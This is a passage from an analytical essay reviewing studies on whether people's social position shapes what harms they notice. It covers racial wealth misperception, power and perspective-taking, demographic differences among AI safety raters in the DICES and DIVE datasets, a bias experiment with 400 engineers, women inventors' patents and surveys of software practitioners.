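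Kraus and colleagues think that Americans are motivated to see their society as fair and steadily improving, and that mentioning 1963 brings this belief to mind. *The Improvement Default* offers an explanation that needs no such motive. People who lack information tend to presume that things have got better, and members of a majority have fewer experiences that would correct them. A company team that merely presumes its old problems are fixed should be easier to correct than one that wants to believe they are.

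About 72% of the respondents were white, and Kraus and colleagues report the errors for all respondents combined. The study is therefore good evidence that Americans misjudge the gap, but weak evidence that advantaged Americans misjudge it more. In *The misperception of racial economic equality*, Onyeador, Kraus and colleagues found an even larger error, about 80 percentage points, in a nationally representative sample of 1,008 adults. Rankin (2017), in *Study Finds White People Wildly Overestimate Racial Economic Equality*, reports an earlier Yale study in which both Black and white people were wrong, and wealthy white people were furthest out. This supports the claim that advantaged people misjudge the gap more, but the difference is one of degree.

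Living near hardship does not reliably correct the error. *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* analyses data from nearly 12,000 people across US counties. Where the Black poverty rate was about ten percentage points higher, the odds that a Black resident believed people of all races have equal opportunities were 11% lower, while the odds for a white resident were 13% higher. The link for white residents disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the people and counties, so poverty itself may not have caused it. Hispanic residents' odds were 17% higher, which is evidence against the expectation that members of one marginalised group will recognise what happens to another.

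Being alert to advantage can also lead people to wrong conclusions. *The White Ceiling Heuristic and the Underestimation of Asian-American Income* found that respondents of all kinds put Asian-American income just below white income, when it is higher. Those who believed most strongly that white people are privileged made the largest errors. They would probably answer a question about Black wealth correctly, but partly because the answer happens to fit their general expectation of white advantage.

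Callaghan, Harouni and colleagues (2021) found in *Testing the efficacy of three informational interventions for reducing misperceptions* that figures corrected such mistakes better than a story did. People who saw data on the wealth gap gave more accurate estimates for at least 18 months. A message about a single Black family facing racial inequality did not change people's estimates. This is not very surprising, because participants had to estimate a number and one family's story does not supply it. A refuge worker's account of two women might still teach a team how stalkers use a location feature, even if it doesn't show how often this happens.

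### Power and other people's viewpoints

Medina's account of arrogance suggests that power makes people worse at considering how things look to others. Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2006. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* describes their best-known experiment, in which participants drew a letter E on their own foreheads just before interacting with a partner. They could draw it so that it read correctly to the partner, or so that it read correctly from their own side and looked backwards to everyone else. People made to feel powerful were less likely to draw it for the partner.

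The finding that power affects perspective-taking has not held up well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which failed. That attempt was part of *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which tested ten psychological effects on 2,696 students from 20 institutions and 737 people online. The team consulted the original researchers about materials and procedures where possible, and found no evidence of the effect.

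The method may be partly responsible. Experimenters often induce a feeling of power by asking people to recall an event, and *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* points out that they cannot control how people recall it. Someone who dwells on the circumstances of the event may get into the habit of working out what others were thinking, which power is supposed to discourage. The same paper cites brain-imaging research by Muscatell and colleagues, who found that people of lower social status had more activity in regions used for reasoning about other minds. This is a correlation, and other things associated with status could explain it.

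A few minutes of remembering is also very different from the lead designer's six years without being contradicted. The failed replication removes what looked like the best experimental support for this part of the causal claim, though it does not show that long-held power is harmless.

Some experimental evidence suggests that motive affects whether people recognise racism. Nelson describes a 2004 study in which white participants who first completed an exercise that let them think of themselves as good and moral people were more willing to recognise racism, and the gap between white and Black participants shrank or disappeared. If the result is sound, some of the white participants could recognise racism all along but found it uncomfortable. A company could try the same idea with little effort by having an outsider acknowledge a team's good work before asking what might go wrong.

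### Disadvantaged people who favour the advantaged

The psychologist John Jost has gathered evidence that many marginalised people share the prejudices against their own group, which few should do if they simply saw their situation more clearly. Engelstad reports that in Jost's 2019 review, 40% to 50% of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show an implicit bias in favour of a more advantaged group. They include poor people who favour the rich, gay people who favour straight people, and dark-skinned Chileans who favour light-skinned ones. Black and Coloured children in South Africa favoured white people.

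Jost uses the term *system justification* for the wider tendency to defend existing social arrangements, even at a cost to oneself or one's group. Engelstad cites several possible reasons for it. Experiments have linked time pressure, mental overload and a feeling of lacking control to more conservative views. Believing that the world is fair can also be comforting. The philosopher Susan Brison observes that women who survive a sexual assault may find it less painful to blame themselves than to accept that they could be attacked anywhere. A woman whose stalker keeps finding her might similarly blame herself for being careless with her phone and not suspect the app.

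Psychologists usually measure implicit bias by how quickly people sort words and pictures. They score a person as favouring the rich if that person sorts faster when "rich" shares a key with pleasant words than when "poor" does. Critics argue that this speed may reflect associations common in a society, whether or not the person accepts them. A poor woman who has seen many advertisements could link wealth with pleasant things and still think the rich are overpaid. Individual scores are also unstable, as Holroyd noted, so the 40% to 50% are not a fixed group of people with a settled bias.

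These criticisms do not apply to the questionnaires in which disadvantaged people openly endorse the status quo. Those results are strong evidence against the automatic privilege thesis, which most standpoint theorists already reject. They are much weaker evidence against the difference claim, which compares averages. Even if half of a disadvantaged group shared a prejudice, the group could still notice more on average than an advantaged group in which the prejudice is more common.

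### Judgements of harm

Few of these researchers asked participants to judge harm itself. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports experiments in which participants judged how harmful it was for members of one group to use another group's culture. Black and white participants saw similar levels of harm in blatant cases, such as a party where guests dress up as another culture, but white participants saw less harm than Black participants did in ambiguous cases, such as a work of literature. The researchers proposed that white participants excuse an ambiguous act because they assume the person meant well.

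This is probably the most useful result here for understanding product teams, whose members nearly always know that their colleagues mean well. It suggests that a mixed team would agree about an app built for spying on a partner but disagree about a location feature built for friends. But there is no independent record of how much harm the literature did.

Findings about subjects such as cultural appropriation also may not apply to software. A person who misjudges the national wealth gap might still be good at spotting a dangerous default setting. Most of the participants were Americans, many were students, and nearly all the questions were about race. *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize* extends the research to South Africa, but it is still a study of university students' views on racism. White participants there again acknowledged racism between individuals more readily than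 structural racism.

None of these psychologists observed a product team. Their participants mostly answered alone, without a launch deadline or the risk of offending a colleague. A tester who would rate the location feature 6 out of 7 for danger on a private questionnaire might not mention the danger in a meeting. If she did, a designer who would have rated it 2 might change his mind.

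## Who marks an AI system's output as harmful

Companies that build AI systems pay large numbers of people, called *raters*, to mark outputs such as a chatbot's reply or a generated image as safe or unsafe. Developers use these marks to train and test later versions. Usually three to five raters judge each item, and the company keeps only their combined verdict. In a rating study, researchers ask many people from known social groups to judge the same items and keep every answer to see whether the groups differ. The psychologists' participants mostly answered questions about racism in society, whereas raters judge outputs that a company might release.

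### The DICES conversations

Much of this research starts from DICES, a set of rated chatbot conversations that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. The conversations came from people who were asked to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For the more closely studied part of the set, the researchers recruited 123 raters in the US, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of three age groups and four racial groups. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about matters such as hatred, misinformation and immediate danger to people. A single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. The remaining 104 judged the replies safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the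 time, and were otherwise unsure.

The other part of DICES has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the US. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts together, with 252 raters in total. They used a *multilevel model*, which accounts for some people being strict about everything and some conversations worrying everyone, then estimates what group membership adds. Combinations of race and gender made a difference to the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters reacted especially strongly to the more harmful conversations, but there were only ten.

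The company's safety experts also judged the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. They judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority said safe, and 4% safe when the majority said unsafe. These experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they are the people in the study who most resemble a company's staff. They were much stricter than the deliberately diverse group of outside raters, but unlike a product team's, their job is to look for violations.

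### One reply and five raters

In one DICES conversation, the user writes "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. White mobs in the US lynched thousands of Black people, often by hanging them from trees. Of the 104 raters, 61 marked the reply unsafe and 35 marked it safe. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White raters (nine people) and 70% of the 23 Black raters (16 people) marked it unsafe. The difference between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller.

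Suppose a company draws five raters to judge this reply. Assume that each White rater has a 36% chance of flagging it, each Black rater has a 70% chance, and all five answer independently. The company could remove the reply if most of the raters flag it, or if at least one does.

| Panel | A majority flags the reply | At least one rater flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Five White raters | 25% | 89% |
| Four White raters and one Black rater | 36% | 95% |
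| Five Black raters | 84% | 99.8% |

Under majority rule, the makeup of the panel matters a great deal, but replacing one White rater with a Black rater helps only a little. If one flag is enough to mark the reply as harmful, even an all-White panel will usually catch it. A company that wants to miss fewer harms could therefore change its rule for combining judgements as well as its choice of raters.

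The second rule removes more harmless replies. If each rater mistakenly flags 10% of harmless replies, a panel of five will remove about 41% of them when one flag is enough, compared with about 1% under majority rule. A reasonable compromise might be to have someone review a reply again if even one rater flags it.

The figures in the table are much less certain than they look. If two more of the 25 White raters had flagged the reply, the 25% would have been 39%. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration. When half of each group would flag a reply, chance alone will produce a gap this wide between samples of this size about 2% of the time, which could mean as many as seven conversations in 350. The history of lynching makes a real difference between the groups plausible here, but one conversation can't show how common such differences are. The five raters' answers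 also wouldn't be independent if they discussed the reply in a meeting.

Pooling everyone's verdicts can hide a group's objections even when the researchers have balanced the pool. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, derived simple rules to predict what each group in DICES would flag. For most groups, some rules identified replies that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Adding these rules to the majority's would catch such replies but also produce more wrong flags.

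The same thing can happen when AI systems do the rating. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI judge agrees with human raters well enough to replace them. Four AI models passed when compared with the whole DICES pool. When the researchers compared them with each of 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed for Latinx raters.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

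*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, which moved from chatbots to generated images and used many more raters. The researchers recruited 637 people online, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person judged about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the text prompts that had produced them. They scored each image for how harmful they found it themselves and, separately, for how harmful they thought others would find it.

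The differences between groups were real but small. When a woman and a man scored harm to themselves, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure for Black compared with White raters was 0.57, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. For the youngest compared with the oldest raters, it was 0.503, almost no difference. All these figures were closer to 0.50 when people scored harm to others.

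The researchers also simulated a company asking only five people about each image and averaging their scores. They looked for images that five raters from one group would probably flag and five from outside it would probably pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, there were 24 to 28 such images among the 450 that involved bias, or about 6%. A company that left out one of these groups would judge the great majority of images the same way, but 6% would still be many images if the company had a very large number to judge.

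*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same people's ratings of the same images as DIVE, so it does not independently confirm DIVE's findings. It compared the two kinds of score on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
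| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and White raters is 0.39 points for harm to self and 0.19 for harm to others. White raters found the images less harmful than any other group did, but they knew that other people might react differently. They rated harm to others at 1.04 on average, higher than the average of about 0.87 that the five ethnic groups gave for harm to themselves. Men also rated harm to others higher than women rated harm to themselves. These are averages over many images, so White raters may still have misjudged which ones would offend others. But the result suggests a very cheap measure for a company, which is to ask reviewers how an item might harm other people as well as what they think of it themselves.

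Wang and colleagues also tested whether the differences arose because people react more strongly to images of their own group. The gap between women's two scores was 0.155 points smaller than the gap between men's, and it was still 0.140 points smaller after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Removing 200 images about race and nationality changed the comparison between White and other raters just as little. If women mainly recognised dangers that they knew from their own lives, the difference between women and men should have shrunk much more. Perhaps women in this sample were readier to call an image harmful whatever it showed, so a higher score alone doesn't show better judgement.

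Some ratings also measured something other than harm. Many of the raters' 5,372 comments objected to distorted faces or images that did not match the prompt. Others criticised the prompt itself, even when the image was harmless.

### How little a person's group predicts

Even where groups differ on average, their members may disagree with one another almost as much as with outsiders. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) warn against the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In the lynching case, someone who guessed each rater's verdict from their race would be wrong about 16 of the 48 raters (nine White and seven Black). Someone who ignored race and always guessed "unsafe" would be wrong about 23. Knowing a rater's race therefore improves the guesses, but many are still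 wrong, even in a case that the researchers picked for its wide gap.

To test this on a larger scale, Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 ratings of social media comments by 5,002 Americans. They trained a model to predict whether a given person would call a given comment toxic, based partly on that person's other ratings. They then added information about the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained versions with people shuffled between groups at random. None of the four characteristics significantly improved the predictions. For example, on a 100-point measure of accuracy, the predictions for women scored 62.23 without the gender information, 62.25 with it and 62.41 with the shuffled groups.

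However, the model already knew how each person had rated other comments, so group membership may have added little information. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics, age most of all, do help predict ratings in this same collection of comments, though only weakly in DICES. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test by predicting the ratings of people the model had never encountered, using DICES and four other collections with 2,614 raters in total. Giving the model a new rater's age, gender, race and education made almost no difference to its accuracy. For raters it already knew, the same details did help, but mainly for people with an unusual combination of them. The model had apparently learned to recognise these individuals but had learned little about their groups.

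In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) measured the remaining group differences. Some raters are stricter overall than others, and demographics accounted for about 9% of this variation in DIVE, 7% in the larger part of DICES and 5% on average across eight collections. The rest of the variation is between people with the same recorded demographics. These figures cover only overall strictness, so groups could still differ more over particular kinds of content.

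There is some evidence that raters' characteristics affect what they mark as harmful. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four collections of ratings of hateful or offensive text. In two, no characteristic of the raters made a reliable difference by itself, though in one of these, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In a third collection, women may have given higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. But when the researchers split that collection's raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately, only about half of the effects appeared in both. An effect found in one study of a few dozen or a few hundred raters may therefore not appear in the next.

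Maurer and colleagues also suggest why some earlier work found larger differences. One person may contribute dozens of ratings, and if researchers treat these as independent evidence, a single strict woman could lead them to conclude that women in general are strict. An earlier analysis of one of the four collections had found differences between groups, but these disappeared once Maurer and colleagues adjusted for how strict each rater was. The differences in DIVE, however, remained when Saakyan and colleagues made a similar adjustment.

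A broad pool of raters is therefore useful to a company, but hiring one person from each group is a poor way to build it. The 23 Black raters in DICES disagreed about the lynching reply, and a company that hired only one of them might well have hired one of the seven who did not flag it. Another approach is to choose people for what they know about a harm rather than by group.

### Whose rating is right

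A rating study can show that two groups disagree, but it has no independent record of who was harmed. When Saakyan and colleagues compared raters from different parts of the world, they estimated that roughly 10% of items would seem unsafe to most people in one cultural group and safe to most people in the others. The share fell to about 3% when they required stronger evidence. One of these items was a comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would "wise up". All five raters from more traditional countries considered it harmful, and none of the eight from more secular countries did. The traditional raters may have noticed an injury that the others overlooked, or they may just have disliked criticism of a powerful institution, so the disagreement is weak evidence that the secular raters missed a harm.

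Some disagreements come from misapplied or unclear instructions rather than from values. Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES raters had marked good refusals as unsafe because of what the user had said, although the instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot's reply. Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of correcting a false or hateful statement. The experts considered these replies safe, but the instructions were unclear on this point. A company should address the first problem by training its raters and the second by rewriting its policy, and neither requires different raters.

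Experts do not provide a neutral standard. In DIVE, raters trained in safety policy passed many images involving bias that the diverse raters considered harmful, which appears to be the opposite of the DICES result. Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose the images. They gave priority to those that the submitter had called unsafe and most of the trained raters had called safe, which was bound to make the trained raters look lenient. Rastogi and colleagues also did not know the trained raters' gender, age or ethnicity, so they could not say whether training or social position explained these raters' judgments. Experts also disagree among themselves. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who judged the safety of AI in mental health care were divided by their professional frameworks and norms rather than by demographics.

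It is also unclear how far these findings apply to a company's own staff. The DIVE raters were online workers who received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. A White engineer may differ from a White online worker in income, schooling and politics, and has a stake in the product that the online worker does not. Most importantly, raters work from a list of dangers that somebody else wrote. The messaging-app team might well have answered "yes" if asked whether the location feature could help someone find a person who was hiding from them, but nobody had thought to ask.

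## What studies of software builders find

The people who build a product choose its data, default settings and tests, so studies of builders are more relevant to technology teams than studies of students or raters. Most of the research on builders records only what they report about their own work, but one experiment measured the work itself.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. An employer could use such a program to screen applicants, and if it underrated women, some women would be turned down for jobs they could do well. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people. The researchers knew these people's real scores from an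 international survey of adult skills, so they could check all 8.2 million predictions. The researchers also entered pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether a program scored them differently.

About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where they did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. Among the bootcamp participants, 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company.

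The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| What the engineers received | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Flawed training data, with gaps like those in real data | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative training data | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less and not because they were less biased |
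| Flawed data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting for the gaps | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and produced worse programs than engineers who got only the reminder |

Within each group, they also varied the rewards for good predictions at random.

A shorter account of the experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), describes the flawed data as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. A program trained on data that leaves out women who are good at maths will learn to predict that women are bad at it, whatever the engineer believes.

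The flawed data caused most of the bias. Engineers with better data spent more hours on the job and responded more to the rewards, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the improvement from better data.

The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. This counts against a simple version of the difference claim, because the harm would fall on women, and a woman who writes software has probably come across the idea that women are bad at maths. The result is harder to dismiss than a disagreement between raters, because the researchers could compare every program with the real scores.

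The experiment's result is better supported for gender than for race. Women were 29% of the engineers, or roughly 115 people. Only about 5%, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them and the other engineers. Most of the engineers who were not White were East Asian or Indian, and the stereotype about maths does not usually target those groups.

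The experiment also measured what the engineers produced, not what they noticed. Some of the women may have suspected that the data left out people like them but not known how to correct for it. Most of the engineers who received instructions for correcting it did not follow them. An engineer's unspoken suspicion would not help the applicants, but a company that wants to use what its engineers notice would need to know whether the women didn't suspect a problem or didn't know how to fix it.

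VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, made the finding sound quite different, although the article reports that individual engineers were more or less equally biased. The groups differed in how alike their members' mistakes were. If one man's program overrated an applicant, another man's program was likely to overrate the same applicant. Averaging two men's predictions therefore removed less of the error than averaging a man's and a woman's.

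### Why a mixed average is more accurate

An average is more accurate than a single prediction to the extent that the errors in it cancel out. The *variance* of a set of errors measures how widely they scatter. If two engineers' errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is:

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves the variance if the two engineers' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but does not reduce it if they always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1).

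In an invented example, each engineer's errors have a variance of 100, so a typical error is about 10 points. The errors of two engineers have a correlation of 0.6 if they are the same gender and 0.2 if they are a man and a woman.

| Whose predictions are averaged | Variance | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 100 | 10.0 |
| Two men | 80 | 8.9 |
| One man and one woman | 60 | 7.7 |
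| Eight men | 65 | 8.1 |
| Four men and four women | 45 | 6.7 |

The woman in the pair is no better at the job than the men, but she and one man together are more accurate than a group of eight men. Adding more men to the group could never bring the variance below 60, because the mistakes the men share account for that much of it.

Cowgill and colleagues found that mixing men's and women's predictions made them more accurate. This is good evidence for what Jeong calls the epistemic diversity thesis, that a group gains from members who err differently, but not for the thesis that some members are better inquirers. It also doesn't show that mixing makes predictions fairer, because averaging does not remove a bias that everyone has. If all eight programs rate women four points too low, their average will too, whoever wrote them.

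The engineers also never worked in teams, so nobody could interrupt a colleague or defer to a more senior one. The researchers combined the engineers' predictions afterwards. In a meeting, the first person to speak may sway the rest, making their errors no longer independent. Most product decisions also can't be averaged. For example, the location feature in the messaging app is either on or off by default.

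The same logic applies to spotting dangers if the team acts on whatever any member finds. Cowgill and colleagues give some reason to hope that a man and a woman would overlook fewer of the same dangers than two men would, but they measured errors in predicted test scores, and overlooked dangers may not follow the same pattern.

### What inventors choose to work on

The engineers in the experiment were all given a problem to solve. Inventors have more say in what they work on, and among them gender does seem to make a difference. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) studied US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Koning explains in The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent* that they used software from the National Library of Medicine to classify 441,504 patents as having a female focus, a male focus or neither, based on each patent's title, abstract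 and the start of its summary.

Koning and colleagues report in their abstract that patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021) gives a figure of 18% for teams made up mostly of women. It also gives an estimate of about 6,500 inventions for women that nobody developed because so few inventors were women. This estimate is much less certain than the percentages because it assumes that additional women would have invented the same sorts of things as the women who got patents.

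The 35% figure is a relative difference, and the absolute gap is smaller. If 12 in every 100 patents from men's teams focused on women's health, for instance, about 16 in every 100 from women's teams would. Most inventions by women would then be about something else, and men, who hold most of the patents, would still have produced most of the inventions for women.

One explanation is that women go into fields such as gynaecology, where almost any invention is for women. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference appears across research areas and decades. An earlier draft, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), found a larger difference when the lead inventor was a woman, as one would expect if the difference depends on who picks the problem. But the patents don't show why she picked the problem. She may have noticed a need that her male colleagues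 had missed, or they may have known about it and cared less.

In the finding most relevant to product teams, McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that women working on inventions for everyone are more likely than men to adapt existing treatments for diseases such as diabetes and stroke to women's needs. They are also more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently, for example whether a drug has worse side effects in women. A team that never runs this test will not find such harm, however honestly it reads its results.

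A person's experience may influence which questions they ask more than how well they answer a question they are given. That may explain why the patent study found a difference between men and women and the experiment with engineers did not. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, but if it is right, a company should involve people with relevant experience when it decides what to build and what to test. It would gain much less from asking a woman to code a location feature that others have already designed.

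### Who reports ethical problems at work

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked 217 people who work in software what ethical concerns they had noticed in their own companies, which neither of the other two studies did. They recruited respondents online from more than 100 companies. They defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that might harm users or society, and gave respondents a list that included privacy, accessibility and scams. 123 respondents (57%) said that their employer's software raised at least some ethical issues.

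Olson and colleagues report that people from marginalised groups named problems more often. They found statistically significant differences by gender, nationality, country of residence, class and years of experience. They list no such difference for race or disability, although their abstract mentions both.

People who report more problems may be more alert, or they may work for companies with more problems to report. A man whose employer makes booking software for dentists probably has less to report than a woman whose employer sells its users' data. The respondents were describing different products, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

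The make-up of the sample is another difficulty. After a first round of recruitment, the researchers looked for more women, more people who were not White and more people from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This balanced the sample on each characteristic separately, but hardly at all on combinations of them.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
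| Men | 63 | 14 |
| Women | 7 | 69 |

More than half of the respondents were White men from the Global North (62) or Black women from the Global South (61). Comparing women with men in this survey therefore largely means comparing people in Africa with people in Europe and North America, who have different employers and different laws. When Olson and colleagues looked at gender and region together, men in the Global North differed significantly from women in the Global South on seven of the survey's questions. They list no significant difference between men and women in the same region. Gender may still matter, because the survey had only 24 women living in the Global North and 12 men living in the Global South, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

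Respondents who had reported a problem also answered questions about what happened when they spoke up. About 61% felt their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues. Women felt this more often than men, and Black respondents more often than White ones. Women were also more likely to take their concerns to senior colleagues. If testimonial injustice were at work, one would expect the opposite, since hearers prejudiced against women or Black people should believe them less.

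Olson and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in South Africa, which 72 of the practitioners came from. They point to Ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises people's responsibilities to their community, and to South African corporate governance rules, under which companies should consider employees and communities as well as shareholders. The survey did not measure either influence. A simpler possibility is that a Black woman in Johannesburg may work mostly with other Black people, so racial prejudice affects her less at work than it would in London.

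One result suggests that region matters more than gender here. When asked how often their views had changed the final product, both women and men in the Global South reported more influence than women in the Global North. The survey is therefore weak evidence against testimonial injustice. The evidence would be stronger if the women and men had taken similar complaints to the same managers. People also can't always tell whether others discount what they say. For example, a manager may thank someone for a report and then ignore it.

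The survey is more informative about pressure at work, although it relies on what people remember and are willing to tell. Of the 181 people who answered the question, 68 said an employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. Eight respondents described companies that pushed teams to collect more data than they disclosed to users. Others said their companies had neglected features for disabled users to save time or money. These teams knew about the problem and went ahead, which is the fourth point of failure.

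Of the 22 respondents who said their team's first priority in developing features was to meet deadlines, 14 thought this interfered with ethics. Of the 25 whose teams put investors first, 14 thought the same of that priority. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a dissertation based on interviews with nine practitioners, interviewees similarly blamed pressure for speed, along with design assumptions that left some users out.

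The survey also found signs of the first point of failure. About 37% of respondents said that their employer rarely or never considered whether a new feature might affect some groups of users differently. Members of the messaging app's team would be among that 37%, and they could truthfully have answered that they knew of no ethical issues.

### Which complaints colleagues take seriously

Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, draws on interviews with 75 people who work with technology, including developers, researchers and activists, most of whom worked for companies. Widder asked many of them which parts of their work they found exciting and which were a chore. The chore they named most often was the paperwork needed to release a new system, including questionnaires on ethics. One engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out how to complete these steps for one product,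 and her colleagues had left them to her ever since.

This paperwork often includes a *model card*, a short document that describes what an AI model is for and where it performs badly. Another engineer disliked filling in these cards because the answers were subjective and a colleague might answer differently. His team was therefore building software to calculate the answers from the data and the model.

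Such software can save time and catch errors, but it also hides disagreements that might be useful. Suppose the messaging company had a form that asked how someone might misuse the location feature. The lead designer might write "none known", while the tester who worried about her ex would write a paragraph. The difference between their answers is the most useful thing on the form. A program that measures location accuracy would not reproduce it.

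Widder's main example is a woman of colour who worked on virtual-reality software that showed her white hands in place of her own. She asked her team to let users choose a skin colour and to let people with one hand use the product, as a rival company already did. She first cited research on how diversity brings customers back. When this did not work, she described her own reaction to the white hands and said that users might react even more strongly. She worried that her colleagues would see this as a quirk of hers, so she decided not to press too hard. They told her that nobody had asked for these features, and the team eventually made the hands grey for everyone.

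She noticed the problem because the hands she saw every time she used the product didn't look like hers, much as Elsabeth noticed the missing door buttons. Her colleagues seem to have understood her at least partly, since they changed the colour. She disliked the change because it removed the white hands but didn't give anyone hands that looked like their own.

A company can reasonably ask for more evidence than one employee's reaction, which doesn't show how many users share it. But this team could have found out by asking users with darker skin. Instead it relied on requests from paying customers, and people put off by the white hands might never have become customers. A team can investigate a personal complaint without treating it as proof. In the stalking case, the tester's remark would have been a good reason to phone a refuge.

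Some of Widder's participants found it easier to speak from experience among people with similar experiences. One woman said that discussing AI ethics with only female colleagues felt like talking about their lives, whereas with men it felt abstract. Another remembered a class in which men chose to present a news story about Google detecting a woman's pregnancy before she knows of it. They led a discussion of periods and pregnancy without acknowledging that some of the women present had first-hand experience of these.

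Widder concludes that companies take AI ethics more seriously when it looks like engineering, with numbers and automated checks, and that this makes it harder for people to raise a problem they know from experience. As a remedy, Widder proposes "humble technical practices", meaning measurements reported along with their limits. A model card could give an accuracy figure and list the groups the tests left out.

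The interviews show that such dismissals happen, but not how common they are or whether they depend on who is complaining. A White man who complained that a headset gave him headaches might also have been told that nobody else had asked for a change. The 75 participants included 57 men and only 13 women. Widder heard only the participants' accounts, and some described concerns that their employers had failed to address. Widder also uses Dotson's theory, among others, to interpret the interviews, so they illustrate that theory better than they test it.

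### What builders believe about diverse teams

Of the 61 practitioners in the survey by Malik and colleagues, 67% believed that diverse and inclusive teams reduce bias in AI systems, and 87% believed that diverse data does. The belief about data is consistent with the experiment's finding that data caused most of the bias.

Only about six of the 61 respondents (10%) thought that diverse teams made little or no difference. Men were no more likely than other respondents to hold this view. Malik and colleagues describe it as common among men because 67% of the people who held it were men, but men made up the same share of all respondents.

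Builders seem less sure that identity matters when a question is about their own workplace. Olson and colleagues asked whether employees' identities, such as their race or gender, affected how they prioritised ethical issues. Of the 180 people who answered, 43% said "definitely not" and only 4% said "definitely yes". Someone can believe that diverse teams are better in general without thinking that identity matters among their own colleagues.

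de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked for more detail. In the summer of 2024 they questioned 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal, mostly in interviews. One project translated sign language and another used facial recognition for a cosmetics firm. The researchers grouped what people told them into six roles for diversity:

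- offering different perspectives, which help a team find bias
- making colleagues more empathetic towards users unlike themselves
- drawing attention to systemic discrimination
- making decisions fairer and more inclusive
- combining kinds of expertise to deal with complicated biases
- acting as a general safeguard throughout development

These roles overlap a good deal, and the examples are more persuasive than the list. One participant said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Another said that the team had treated accessibility as a side issue until a deaf colleague led them to rethink how people would interact with the product. A third described revising a set of images to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models did not represent them.

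The case of the deaf colleague is convincing partly because deaf people know a great deal about sign language and being deaf. It fits the narrower view that people are good at finding problems they have experience of. It does not show that a deaf colleague would find more of the dangers in banking software, or that any other kind of diversity would have helped this project as much.

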